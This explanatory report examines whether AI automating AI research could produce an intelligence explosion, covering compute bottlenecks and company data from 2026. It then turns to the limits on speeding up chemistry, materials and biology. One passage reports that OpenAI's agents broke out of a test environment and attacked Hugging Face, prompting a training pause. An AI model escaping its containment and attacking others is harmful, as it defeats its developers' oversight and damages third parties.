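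| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 15× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | None |
| 2.58 | 35× | about 3,200× | None |

The column for 10,000 times as much labour describes a plausible case. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power OpenAI has for running models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

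Whitfill and Wu then link effort to progress. If A is the quality of the algorithms, it improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines how existing progress affects further progress. As algorithms get better, proportional improvements get easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. The exponent λ measures the return to effort, and Whitfill and Wu assume it is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The number of AI researchers a given set of chips can run is proportional to A, so doubling algorithm quality doubles the AI workforce.

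Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of A takes less time than the last. That happens when the powers of A in the formula add up to more than 1, and the sum depends on σ:

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Effort grows in proportion to AI labour |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Effort grows with AI labour, but less than in proportion |
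| σ < 1 | φ > 1 | Effort reaches its ceiling and stops growing |

The condition for σ below 1 is very demanding. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So in their model, the plausibility of a software intelligence explosion depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

### Two estimates from the same data

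Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies had bought. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The estimate was σ = 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee. By this measure, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion.

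Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate under the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. In that case, the amount of compute would matter less than the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. They measured that number by dividing research compute by training compute. Better algorithms do not raise it, because they make experiments and the main training run more efficient in the same proportion. The estimate fell to σ = −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

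The answer reverses because near-frontier experiments became more expensive as compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute over the period. Judged by the falling price of compute, that looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But if companies needed near-frontier experiments, and these were getting more expensive relative to wages, they were paying more for something they could not replace with researchers.

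The data do not show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version. However, if that version were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The first estimate is also less stable than the second. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The latter is below the critical value of 1, but not statistically distinguishable from it. Every variant of the second version gave a result near or below zero.

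A weakness in the data affects the second version most. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. You's later estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of the compute going to experiments, suggests a very different ratio. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. The data behind both estimates also end before AI did much of the research, and cover a far narrower range of labour and compute than an explosion would involve.

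### The dispute over a compute limit

Some writers use data from other industries because good data from AI is lacking. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that if AI research were similar, a software-driven acceleration would fade before AI efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights on labour and capital, an elasticity of about 0.7 implies that unlimited labour could make software progress only about six times faster.

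Tom Davidson sets out the case against this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough. He argues that studies of other industries cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, so applying them to a million-fold increase is a very large extrapolation. The studies also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, whereas an intelligence explosion would bring researchers who think better and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would go about six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the quality of workers surely matters more in research than in a factory.

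Davidson adds that organisations adapt. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but over the years it can find ways of working that use more people and less equipment, so long-run estimates of the elasticity are higher, close to 1. Fast AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early or look for improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models. Progress can continue as long as at least one approach isn't held back by a shortage of chips.

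Davidson also disputes the need for near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it did not.

This argument weakens the near-frontier view but does not refute it. Near-frontier experiments became scarcer, but the experiments companies ran became much larger in absolute terms, which could not happen on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only about 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only larger models, then some of the past progress credited to ideas depended on growing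 compute. AI researchers confined to today's chips might keep finding better algorithms but gain less and less from them.

In Forethought's note, Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1, where the ceiling is at least about 30 times the present pace. In that range, compute would hardly slow progress while total labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but could slow it greatly once labour has grown 100,000-fold. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%. So someone could accept all his arguments and still think a full explosion unlikely.

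### Returns to research and the length of training runs

Even with plenty of chips, ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. The returns to research effort, written r, measure the balance between the two. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce then grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, and fades if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the subfields the 90% range includes values below 1.

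Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be ten times faster than today.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else, including a shortage of compute, limits progress. The averages correspond to φ = −0.01 and λ = 1.40 in Whitfill and Wu's notation. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive because φ and λ add up to 1.39, which is more than 1. If σ is exactly 1, compute and labour have equal weights, and the 1.40 reflects growth in both inputs, then only half of λ counts. The sum is then 0.69, and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, explosive growth would require φ alone to exceed 1, and it is about zero.

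There is reason to suspect that the 1.40 includes a contribution from compute. If it were a return to labour alone, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, even though researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that compute grew rapidly during the period studied, which would bias r upwards. They also give reasons why r might be too low. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and many mediocre researchers may not achieve as much as one brilliant one. They call the evidence on compute itself mixed.

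Training time is a separate limit, because a frontier training run can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends five months on research for a new model and then three months training it. If AI makes the research 100 times faster but training takes just as long, the cycle shrinks from eight months to slightly more than three. That is a speed-up of 2.6, close to the maximum of 2.7 that Amdahl's law gives for research that takes no time at all.

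Developers have two ways to shorten this wait. They can keep improving a model after its main training, as they already do, or use more efficient algorithms to reach a given level of ability sooner. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to nine days if the company wanted an equally capable model, but the run would still take three months if the company used the gain to train a more capable one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method can shorten the wait, so the minimum time AI research requires is unknown.

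Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, a gain of one point corresponds to about 15% more effective compute, and the algorithmic progress needed for each further point takes about 15% more research effort. For the acceleration to continue, an AI system that scores one point higher must therefore make research about 15% more productive.

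To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

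The 9% is probably too high, since the engineers' estimate was very likely an exaggeration. But the 15% threshold assumes that r equals 1. If r were 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would be about 8%, and the present loop would already exceed it on the engineers' figures. The calculation is therefore too rough to show how far away a self-sustaining acceleration is.

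*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports simulations that reflect this uncertainty, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. The most important unknown was how quickly the same chips come to support more AI research. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the 49% covers only whether AI can take over the thinking. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, the chance of an explosion is lower.

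### What the companies reported in 2026

AI took over a large share of the work inside AI companies during 2026. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to figures quoted by Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

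In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, from eWeek, explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. The figure measures how long agents run, including time spent on failed attempts, not what they achieve. Agents also needed human help in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little of the high-level planning.

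If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI's research labour would be 4.1 times the human part. With compute fixed and equal weights, research effort would rise 1.6-fold at σ = 0.5, twofold at σ = 1 and 2.3-fold at σ = 2.58. These results are so close that we can infer little from the present speed of research about which elasticity is right. They differ widely only when labour grows by much larger factors, as the table above shows.

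The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI credits coding agents in part but notes that its stock of chips had also grown significantly, so the rise does not show that agents can get more experiments out of the same compute. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

An interruption at OpenAI suggests that its researchers had ideas for more experiments than its chips could run. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, and in August it placed further restrictions on its new Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI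 analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If researchers had been short of ideas, more of the chips would have stood idle.

The fault that led to the pause also appeared only when a system was running, and it took up more time than most programming errors do. As AI agents do more of the research, developers may have to stop for such faults more often, and faster coding by the agents does not by itself shorten the time developers need to investigate the faults and rebuild safeguards.

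The figures that give the most reason for scepticism come from Google DeepMind's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The company recorded no significant speed-up of its AI research from start to finish, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human input. The share of changes that people handed entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

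The company also tracks its models' ability with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen about 30% faster since April, by 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is compatible with either no acceleration or a substantial one. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power, not to AI doing the research. The assessment of research speed relied partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff, which could easily miss a modest change.

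Google's executives have described the situation differently. In the same week as the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows* (2026) reports that at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement with the company's faster development and better models. By then, Google had released four new versions of Gemini within a few months. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu promised to keep people in charge of the process because of the risk of losing control.

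Research at the company may have sped up between the October report and the November interview, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Brin spoke the same week the report appeared. The executives were probably describing something different from what the report covered. AI can help with nearly every step of building a model, and a company can release models more often, without the models' abilities improving any faster. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements in the published accounts, and the head of a company competing for customers has reason to present its progress as self-reinforcing. The October figures are therefore better evidence about the months they cover, but they end too early to rule out an acceleration in the autumn.

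## How much of chemistry can be simulated or automated?

AI researchers can test nearly all their ideas on computers, but when a chemist has an idea for a better battery material, someone eventually has to make the material and test it. Computers can now screen millions of candidate materials, and robots can do much of the handling in a laboratory. The longest waits come later, when developers test whether the material lasts and whether a factory can make it.

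### One material from calculation to factory

Suppose a team wants a new powder for the positive electrode of a car battery. Each promising candidate goes through six stages. The durations below are rough and vary with the material.

| Stage | Typical duration | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Seconds to days | Computing |
| Synthesis | About a day | Mostly heating and cooling |
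| Purification | Hours to a week | Handling for molecules, reheating for solids |
| Measurement | Minutes for an X-ray scan, days for a first test battery | Mostly handling |
| Stability testing | Months to years | Ageing |
| Scale-up | Years | Building and adjusting equipment, then repeating earlier tests |

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how robots make such powders at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. A centrifuge mixes the ingredients for nine minutes. A furnace heats them slowly to 300 °C, which takes more than two hours, then heats them faster to the reaction temperature and holds them there for four hours. If that temperature is 900 °C, the sample spends about seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool. The X-ray scan that identifies the product takes eight minutes. Robots can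 mix and scan samples all night, but they don't shorten the time each sample needs in the furnace.

Reaction times can sometimes be shortened. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites an automated platform that cut sintering, the heating that fuses a powder's grains, to ten minutes from the usual two to six hours. At the A-Lab, however, slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets that the laboratory failed to make. Two more targets formed when the team ground up the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures.

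Chemists can usually purify a dissolved molecule within hours or days, for instance by letting it crystallise. Solids are harder to purify because chemists often cannot dissolve or evaporate one component of a mixture and leave the rest behind, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues explain in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). Chemists can reheat the sample, but the reaction may still not finish. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

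### What a simulation computes, and where it goes wrong

A quantum-chemical simulation starts from the positions of the atomic nuclei and computes the energy of the electrons around them. Chemists can repeat this for other positions to find the arrangement with the lowest energy, which is the most stable. They can also work out how much energy a reaction releases and the height of its energy barrier, which largely determines its speed.

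The calculation takes a lot of computing power because electrons repel one another, so an exact method has to consider every possible joint arrangement of them. Ten electrons in ten orbitals (regions that hold up to two electrons each) have about 64,000 possible arrangements if half are spin-up and half spin-down. Twenty electrons in 20 orbitals have 34 billion, and 40 in 40 have about 2 × 10²². Chemists therefore use approximations. Coupled cluster, the usual standard of accuracy for small molecules, leaves out the least important joint arrangements. Density functional theory, or DFT, uses the average density of the electrons and adds a correction for their interactions. Machine-learned potentials estimate the energy from patterns in earlier DFT results, without modeling the electrons.

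| Method | Cost of a system twice as large | Cost of a system ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard coupled cluster | 128× | 10,000,000× |
| Standard DFT | 8× | 1,000× |
| Machine-learned potential | 2× | 10× |

Methods that need less computation have made screening very fast. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent access to Alexandria, their database of about 15 million DFT calculations and more than 400 million structures from machine-learned potentials. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. The agent took 4 minutes and 20 seconds to choose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. Pires and colleagues contrast materials research with mathematics because "There is no proof assistant here", and checking whether a laboratory can make a compound often takes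 weeks.

DFT's predicted formation energies are typically wrong by tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, according to Pires and colleagues. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. Most compounds pass this test by a margin about as large as the error, so DFT can easily predict that an unstable compound is stable. Predictions of reaction speed are just as sensitive, because at room temperature an error of 60 meV in the energy barrier changes the predicted speed tenfold.

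DFT's errors are worst where electrons interact strongly, as in many compounds of transition metals and rare earths. DFT predicts that LaMnO₃, an oxide of lanthanum and manganese, is unstable by 120 meV per atom, although chemists have made it many times. When the A-Lab tried to make a related oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every attempt produced LaMnO₃ instead. Szymanski and colleagues think La₅Mn₅O₁₆ probably looked stable only because DFT made LaMnO₃ look too unstable.

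Solvents cause a different problem because their molecules move constantly, so a chemist has to average over a great many arrangements. A simulation of this motion advances in steps of about a femtosecond, so simulating a microsecond takes a billion steps. At one minute per step, that would take 1,900 years. A machine-learned potential can be many thousands of times faster, but it is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data.

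Catalysts often work at defects on their surface, and the surface may rearrange during the reaction. A simulation of a small, perfect piece of crystal leaves out both effects. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) adds that batteries and solid catalysts depend for their function on structure at several scales at once, and that atomic simulations cannot fully capture this.

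A chemist can know a compound's energy accurately and still not know how to make it. Nearly all of the A-Lab's targets were predicted to be stable, and Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between a target's predicted stability and whether the lab made it. Pires and colleagues ranked possible synthesis routes by the energy they release. The ranking did worse than chance at picking out the ingredients that chemists had used, because the routes that release the most energy involve substances that nobody handles in open air.

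Proposed crystals outnumber those that people have made by more than ten to one, according to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025). Much of that gap exists because nobody has tried to make most of the proposed crystals. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Three formed a predicted structure and were new to science, 10 formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and 11 formed mixtures of other substances. At that rate, a laboratory needs about 11 syntheses per new compound.

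The fidelity of simulations varies greatly across chemistry, so one that is an excellent filter for one family of compounds may be nearly useless for another. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single family that chemists already understood well, and another that made none of the 15 sulfides and selenides it tried.

### How a self-driving laboratory chooses experiments

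In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Automating Scientific Discovery* counts a laboratory as self-driving only if it automates both making and measuring a material, so a robot that only mixes hundreds of samples does not qualify. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle that begins with a model of the laboratory's current knowledge. The software picks an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines, which carry it out. The software then analyses the data and updates the model, and the cycle starts again.

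To pick the next experiment, the software gives each possible one a score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the score in a general form:

score = expected value + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ determine how much information, cost and risk count. Suppose the best catalyst so far gives a yield of 60%, and all recipes cost the same and are equally safe. The model predicts a yield of 62%, give or take 1 point, for a recipe close to the best one, and 55%, give or take 15 points, for a recipe in an unexplored region.

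A simple version of the rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction. The first recipe then scores 63 and the second 70, so the robots make the second. If the second recipe yields only 48%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and becomes more certain of them, and the robots probably make the first recipe next. If the rule ignored uncertainty, the software would keep making small changes to the first good recipe it found.

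Knowledge of chemistry can reduce the number of tests further. The A-Lab's software records which pairs of substances react and what they form. If a new recipe would lead to an intermediate product that failed in an earlier test, the software skips that recipe. This removed up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets. For one iron phosphate, the usual intermediates left only 8 meV per atom of energy to drive the last step. The software found a route that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

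Failed experiments are valuable for training models, though scientists rarely publish them. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a model trained on old laboratory records, including failures. Its recipes for one class of materials worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for recipes people chose.

Such searches work best when each test is quick and theory gives little guidance. They also stay within limits that people set. An algorithm that varies ten ingredients will not test an eleventh, even if it would work better. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that self-driving laboratories still depend on such controlled search spaces.

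### From 688 experiments to the laboratories of 2026

In an early success, Burger and colleagues built a mobile robot to search for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The search had ten variables, and testing every combination of just five levels of each would have taken almost ten million experiments. The robot ran 688 in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours, according to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*.

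Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate a speed-up of about 40-fold, assuming a person needs half a day per experiment. The robot completed 43 batches of 16 samples, or one batch about every four working hours. Much of the gain therefore came from running samples in parallel and working through the night, so a single result did not arrive 40 times sooner.

Some newer laboratories have also shortened the wait for each result. PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes tiny lead-free crystals that emit light. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and adjusted the recipe after each one, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026). It averaged six minutes per experiment because the reactions take place in small flowing droplets and instruments measure the product on the spot. At one experiment a day, a typical pace for furnace work,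 120 experiments would take four months.

Tests can also run in parallel. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group with seven self-driving laboratories that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide. The group's scientists could edit the model's assumptions directly when they knew something about the chemistry that the data did not show.

*A mobile robotic process chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for ordinary synthesis that runs a reactor, analyses the product and cleans up before the next run. Its yields and purity match a human chemist's. The researchers project that one robot with several reactors could complete 12 times as many reactions a week as a person.

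In June 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one announced what OpenAI called a "near-autonomous AI chemist". Its robots used microlitres of liquid to test variants of a reaction that drug chemists often struggle with. R&D World reports that people then repeated representative reactions by hand in ordinary vials to confirm the results. The small samples are one reason robots can screen reactions quickly, but someone still has to check whether the results hold in a larger vessel.

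The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the laboratory alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras remotely and try to fix the problem. People also refill the powders and clean the sample holders. Szymanski and colleagues report an average fault rate of 3.9% across the laboratory's stations over a year and a half.

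Small fault rates matter because a long campaign involves many movements. If a robot has a 99.9% chance of performing each movement correctly, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 in a row without a fault. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) criticise designs that assume near-perfect automation, with robot arms that follow fixed paths and need every vial in exactly the right place. They built a system that lets a person steer the arm remotely, for example to pick up a dropped vial. This can shorten an interruption, but only if somebody is on call.

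Some laboratory work is poorly suited to robots. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work with their hands, including some who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion and judge partly by touch whether a capsule is right. Hou and colleagues add that robots for routine tasks such as pipetting are still too expensive and inflexible for most university laboratories.

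### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected publicly to the analysis. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues then re-examined every claimed product, including two that the A-Lab team had made with human help. In a critique submitted by the end of January 2024 (Leeman et al.), they concluded that none of the materials was new.

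Most of the problems came from disorder. Each element in the predicted crystals has its own set of positions, but in real crystals two elements often share one set at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. According to Leeman and colleagues, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably compounds that chemists already knew in this disordered form. Order can produce extra peaks in an X-ray scan, but these may be too weak to see if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons.

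The critics also found fault with the automated analysis. The software identified a product by adjusting a calculated X-ray pattern until it matched the measured one. Some matches were very poor, and a mixture of known compounds fitted some of the measured patterns at least as well. Even a good match is not enough to identify a product, because different structures can produce nearly the same pattern, so chemists also have to rule out every known substance that might have formed.

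Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World reports that he agreed a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had re-examined 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive.

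In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the critics' main point about novelty. They count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but others, including Di Gianluca and colleagues, do not, so the number of successes depends on the definition. The difference can matter in practice because, as Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World, a solid's properties can change dramatically when elements swap places, even if its structure looks the same.

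The robots took 17 days to make the samples, outside experts took about two months to re-examine them, and the correction appeared more than two years after the paper. Most of the delay before the correction was institutional, but the two months suggest that careful checking was much slower than production. A self-driving laboratory that misidentifies a product also bases its next experiments on the mistake. Faster robots would only have produced more doubtful samples, whereas better software for reading X-ray patterns, or a second kind of measurement, would have caught some of the errors.

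### Why scale-up and durability tests are still slow

A powder that passes all these checks exists only in grams, and a battery factory needs tonnes. A vessel ten times as large in every dimension holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface, so each litre has a tenth of the area through which it can lose heat. A reaction that stays cool in a flask can overheat in a plant, and the middle of a large furnace load warms later than its edges. The product may have larger grains or more impurities than the laboratory sample, so engineers have to repeat tests that the sample already passed.

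Durability tests take even longer compared with the work before them. One automated line for organic solar cells can make and measure an estimated 216 devices in a working day, according to the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. But buyers expect solar panels to last more than 20 years.

Suppose the battery team wants its powder to survive 1,000 charges. Charging and discharging take three hours each, so a battery completes four cycles a day and the test takes 250 days. The team runs the test three times, first on small laboratory cells, then on cells from a pilot plant and then on cells from the production line. The table compares three versions of this project in days, using invented but plausible figures for the other steps.

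| Step | By hand | With AI screening and a self-driving laboratory | Also with faster building and faster charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten rounds of synthesis | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Cycling laboratory cells | 250 | 250 | 83 |
| Pilot plant and first batch | 180 | 180 | 60 |
| Cycling pilot cells | 250 | 250 | 83 |
| Production line and first batch | 180 | 180 | 60 |
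| Cycling production cells | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,210 | 1,121 | 547 |

Screening and robots make the first two steps nine times faster, but the whole project only 8% faster. In the last column, we assume that the team builds its plants in a third of the time and charges and discharges the first two sets of cells in an hour each way, which more than halves the total. However, fast charging heats a battery and damages it in ways that slow charging does not. The quicker test therefore has lower fidelity, so the team still runs the last test at normal speed.

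Batteries also age when nobody uses them. By a common rule of thumb, ageing reactions double in speed with every 10 °C, so ten years of ageing at 25 °C would take 15 months at 55 °C. The rule fails if the heat starts reactions that hardly occur at normal temperatures. Software can predict a battery's life from its first few hundred cycles, which lets a team drop weak candidates early. The prediction is least reliable for a new material, because there is no data on how that material fails.

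A rich or hurried developer can save more time by overlapping the steps. A team that starts building the pilot plant while the laboratory cells are still cycling saves months if the cells pass, but wastes the money spent on the plant if they fail. Better simulation would make failure less likely, though it would not shorten the test.

Real projects often take longer than the table suggests. In 1997, a group at the University of Texas reported lithium iron phosphate, now one of the most common battery materials. The first widely sold power tools with such batteries appeared about nine years later. Researchers spent part of that time improving the material's poor conductivity, and better simulation and faster synthesis might have shortened that work.

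The length of a durability test also depends on how long the material must last in use. A chemical plant that replaces its catalyst every month needs to test it for only about a month. A car maker that promises ten years of service needs either a very long test or a reliable way to extrapolate from a short one.

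## Why does biology wait for living things, and how much of the wait can be removed?

Battery developers wait mostly at the end of a project, while the material ages. Biologists often wait from the first test on, because cells have to divide, embryos develop or a disease run its course before there is anything to measure. Robots and AI hardly speed up these processes, but they do speed up the work around them, which still takes most of the time in many projects.

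### From cell extracts to patients

The table gives rough times for the biology alone, which is only part of the loop time.

| System | Typical time for one result | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-free reaction | 6 to 20 hours | Speed of the reactions |
| Bacteria | 1 to 3 days | Cell division |
| Human cells | Minutes to months | Response, division or development |
| Mice | Weeks to three years | Breeding, disease or ageing |
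| Clinical trial | Months to many years | Recruitment, course of the disease and follow-up |

A cell-free reaction makes protein with an extract from broken-up cells, so nothing has to grow during the test. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues left most of their reactions for 20 hours and shook some in a machine for only six. The bacteria that supply the extract do need time to grow, but a laboratory can make a large batch of extract in advance, freeze it, and then run thousands of reactions at once. It still has to wait for the results of one round if the next round's recipes depend on them.

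The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. At that rate one cell can become a billion in ten hours, so biologists leave their plates overnight and look for colonies in the morning. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a robotic system that picks out 2,000 colonies an hour, more than 20 times as many as a person can. The robot lets a laboratory test far more strains at once, but each colony still takes just as long to grow. Switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten minutes, can shorten the wait, though biologists know much less about it than about *E. coli*.

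Human cells in a dish divide about once a day at best, so the same billion cells would take a month. The wait also depends on what the experiment measures. Some signals inside a cell change within 15 minutes of a dose, whereas stem cells need weeks to turn into retinal cells. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a robot that searched for the best way to grow such retinal cells. It tested 143 sets of conditions in 111 days, an average of one result every 19 hours, by growing many cultures at the same time. Each culture still took weeks.

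Mice gestate for three weeks and can breed at about seven weeks old, so a generation takes at least ten weeks. Combining several altered genes in one mouse used to take a year or more of crossbreeding. Since 2013 biologists have been able to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change several genes at once in a fertilised egg, which removes most of those generations. Much of the breeding time that had seemed biologically necessary was therefore avoidable.

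The wait for animals to age is harder to avoid. Mice live for two to three years, and a study of 1,000 mice gives a more precise answer than a study of 100 but finishes no sooner. Researchers can get results faster with killifish, which live for about half a year, or roundworms, which live for about three weeks. But a drug that lengthens a worm's life is less likely to work in people than one that lengthens a mouse's.

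### The project that shrinks from 36 months to 3.6

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how far general-purpose AI could speed up biomedical research. They looked for reported speed-ups in studies published up to March 2025 and found 20 in 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very large (above 50-fold for cognitive tasks and above 10-fold for physical ones).

The largest speed-ups came in work that needs only a computer. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes each, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another completed a standard comparison of gene activity in 5 minutes, which usually takes specialists 10 to 12 hours. Physical work sped up less. A robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. An automated protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, compared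 with the usual 6 to 12. Its developers thought it could take one or two weeks if the machines ran without a break, but they had not done this.

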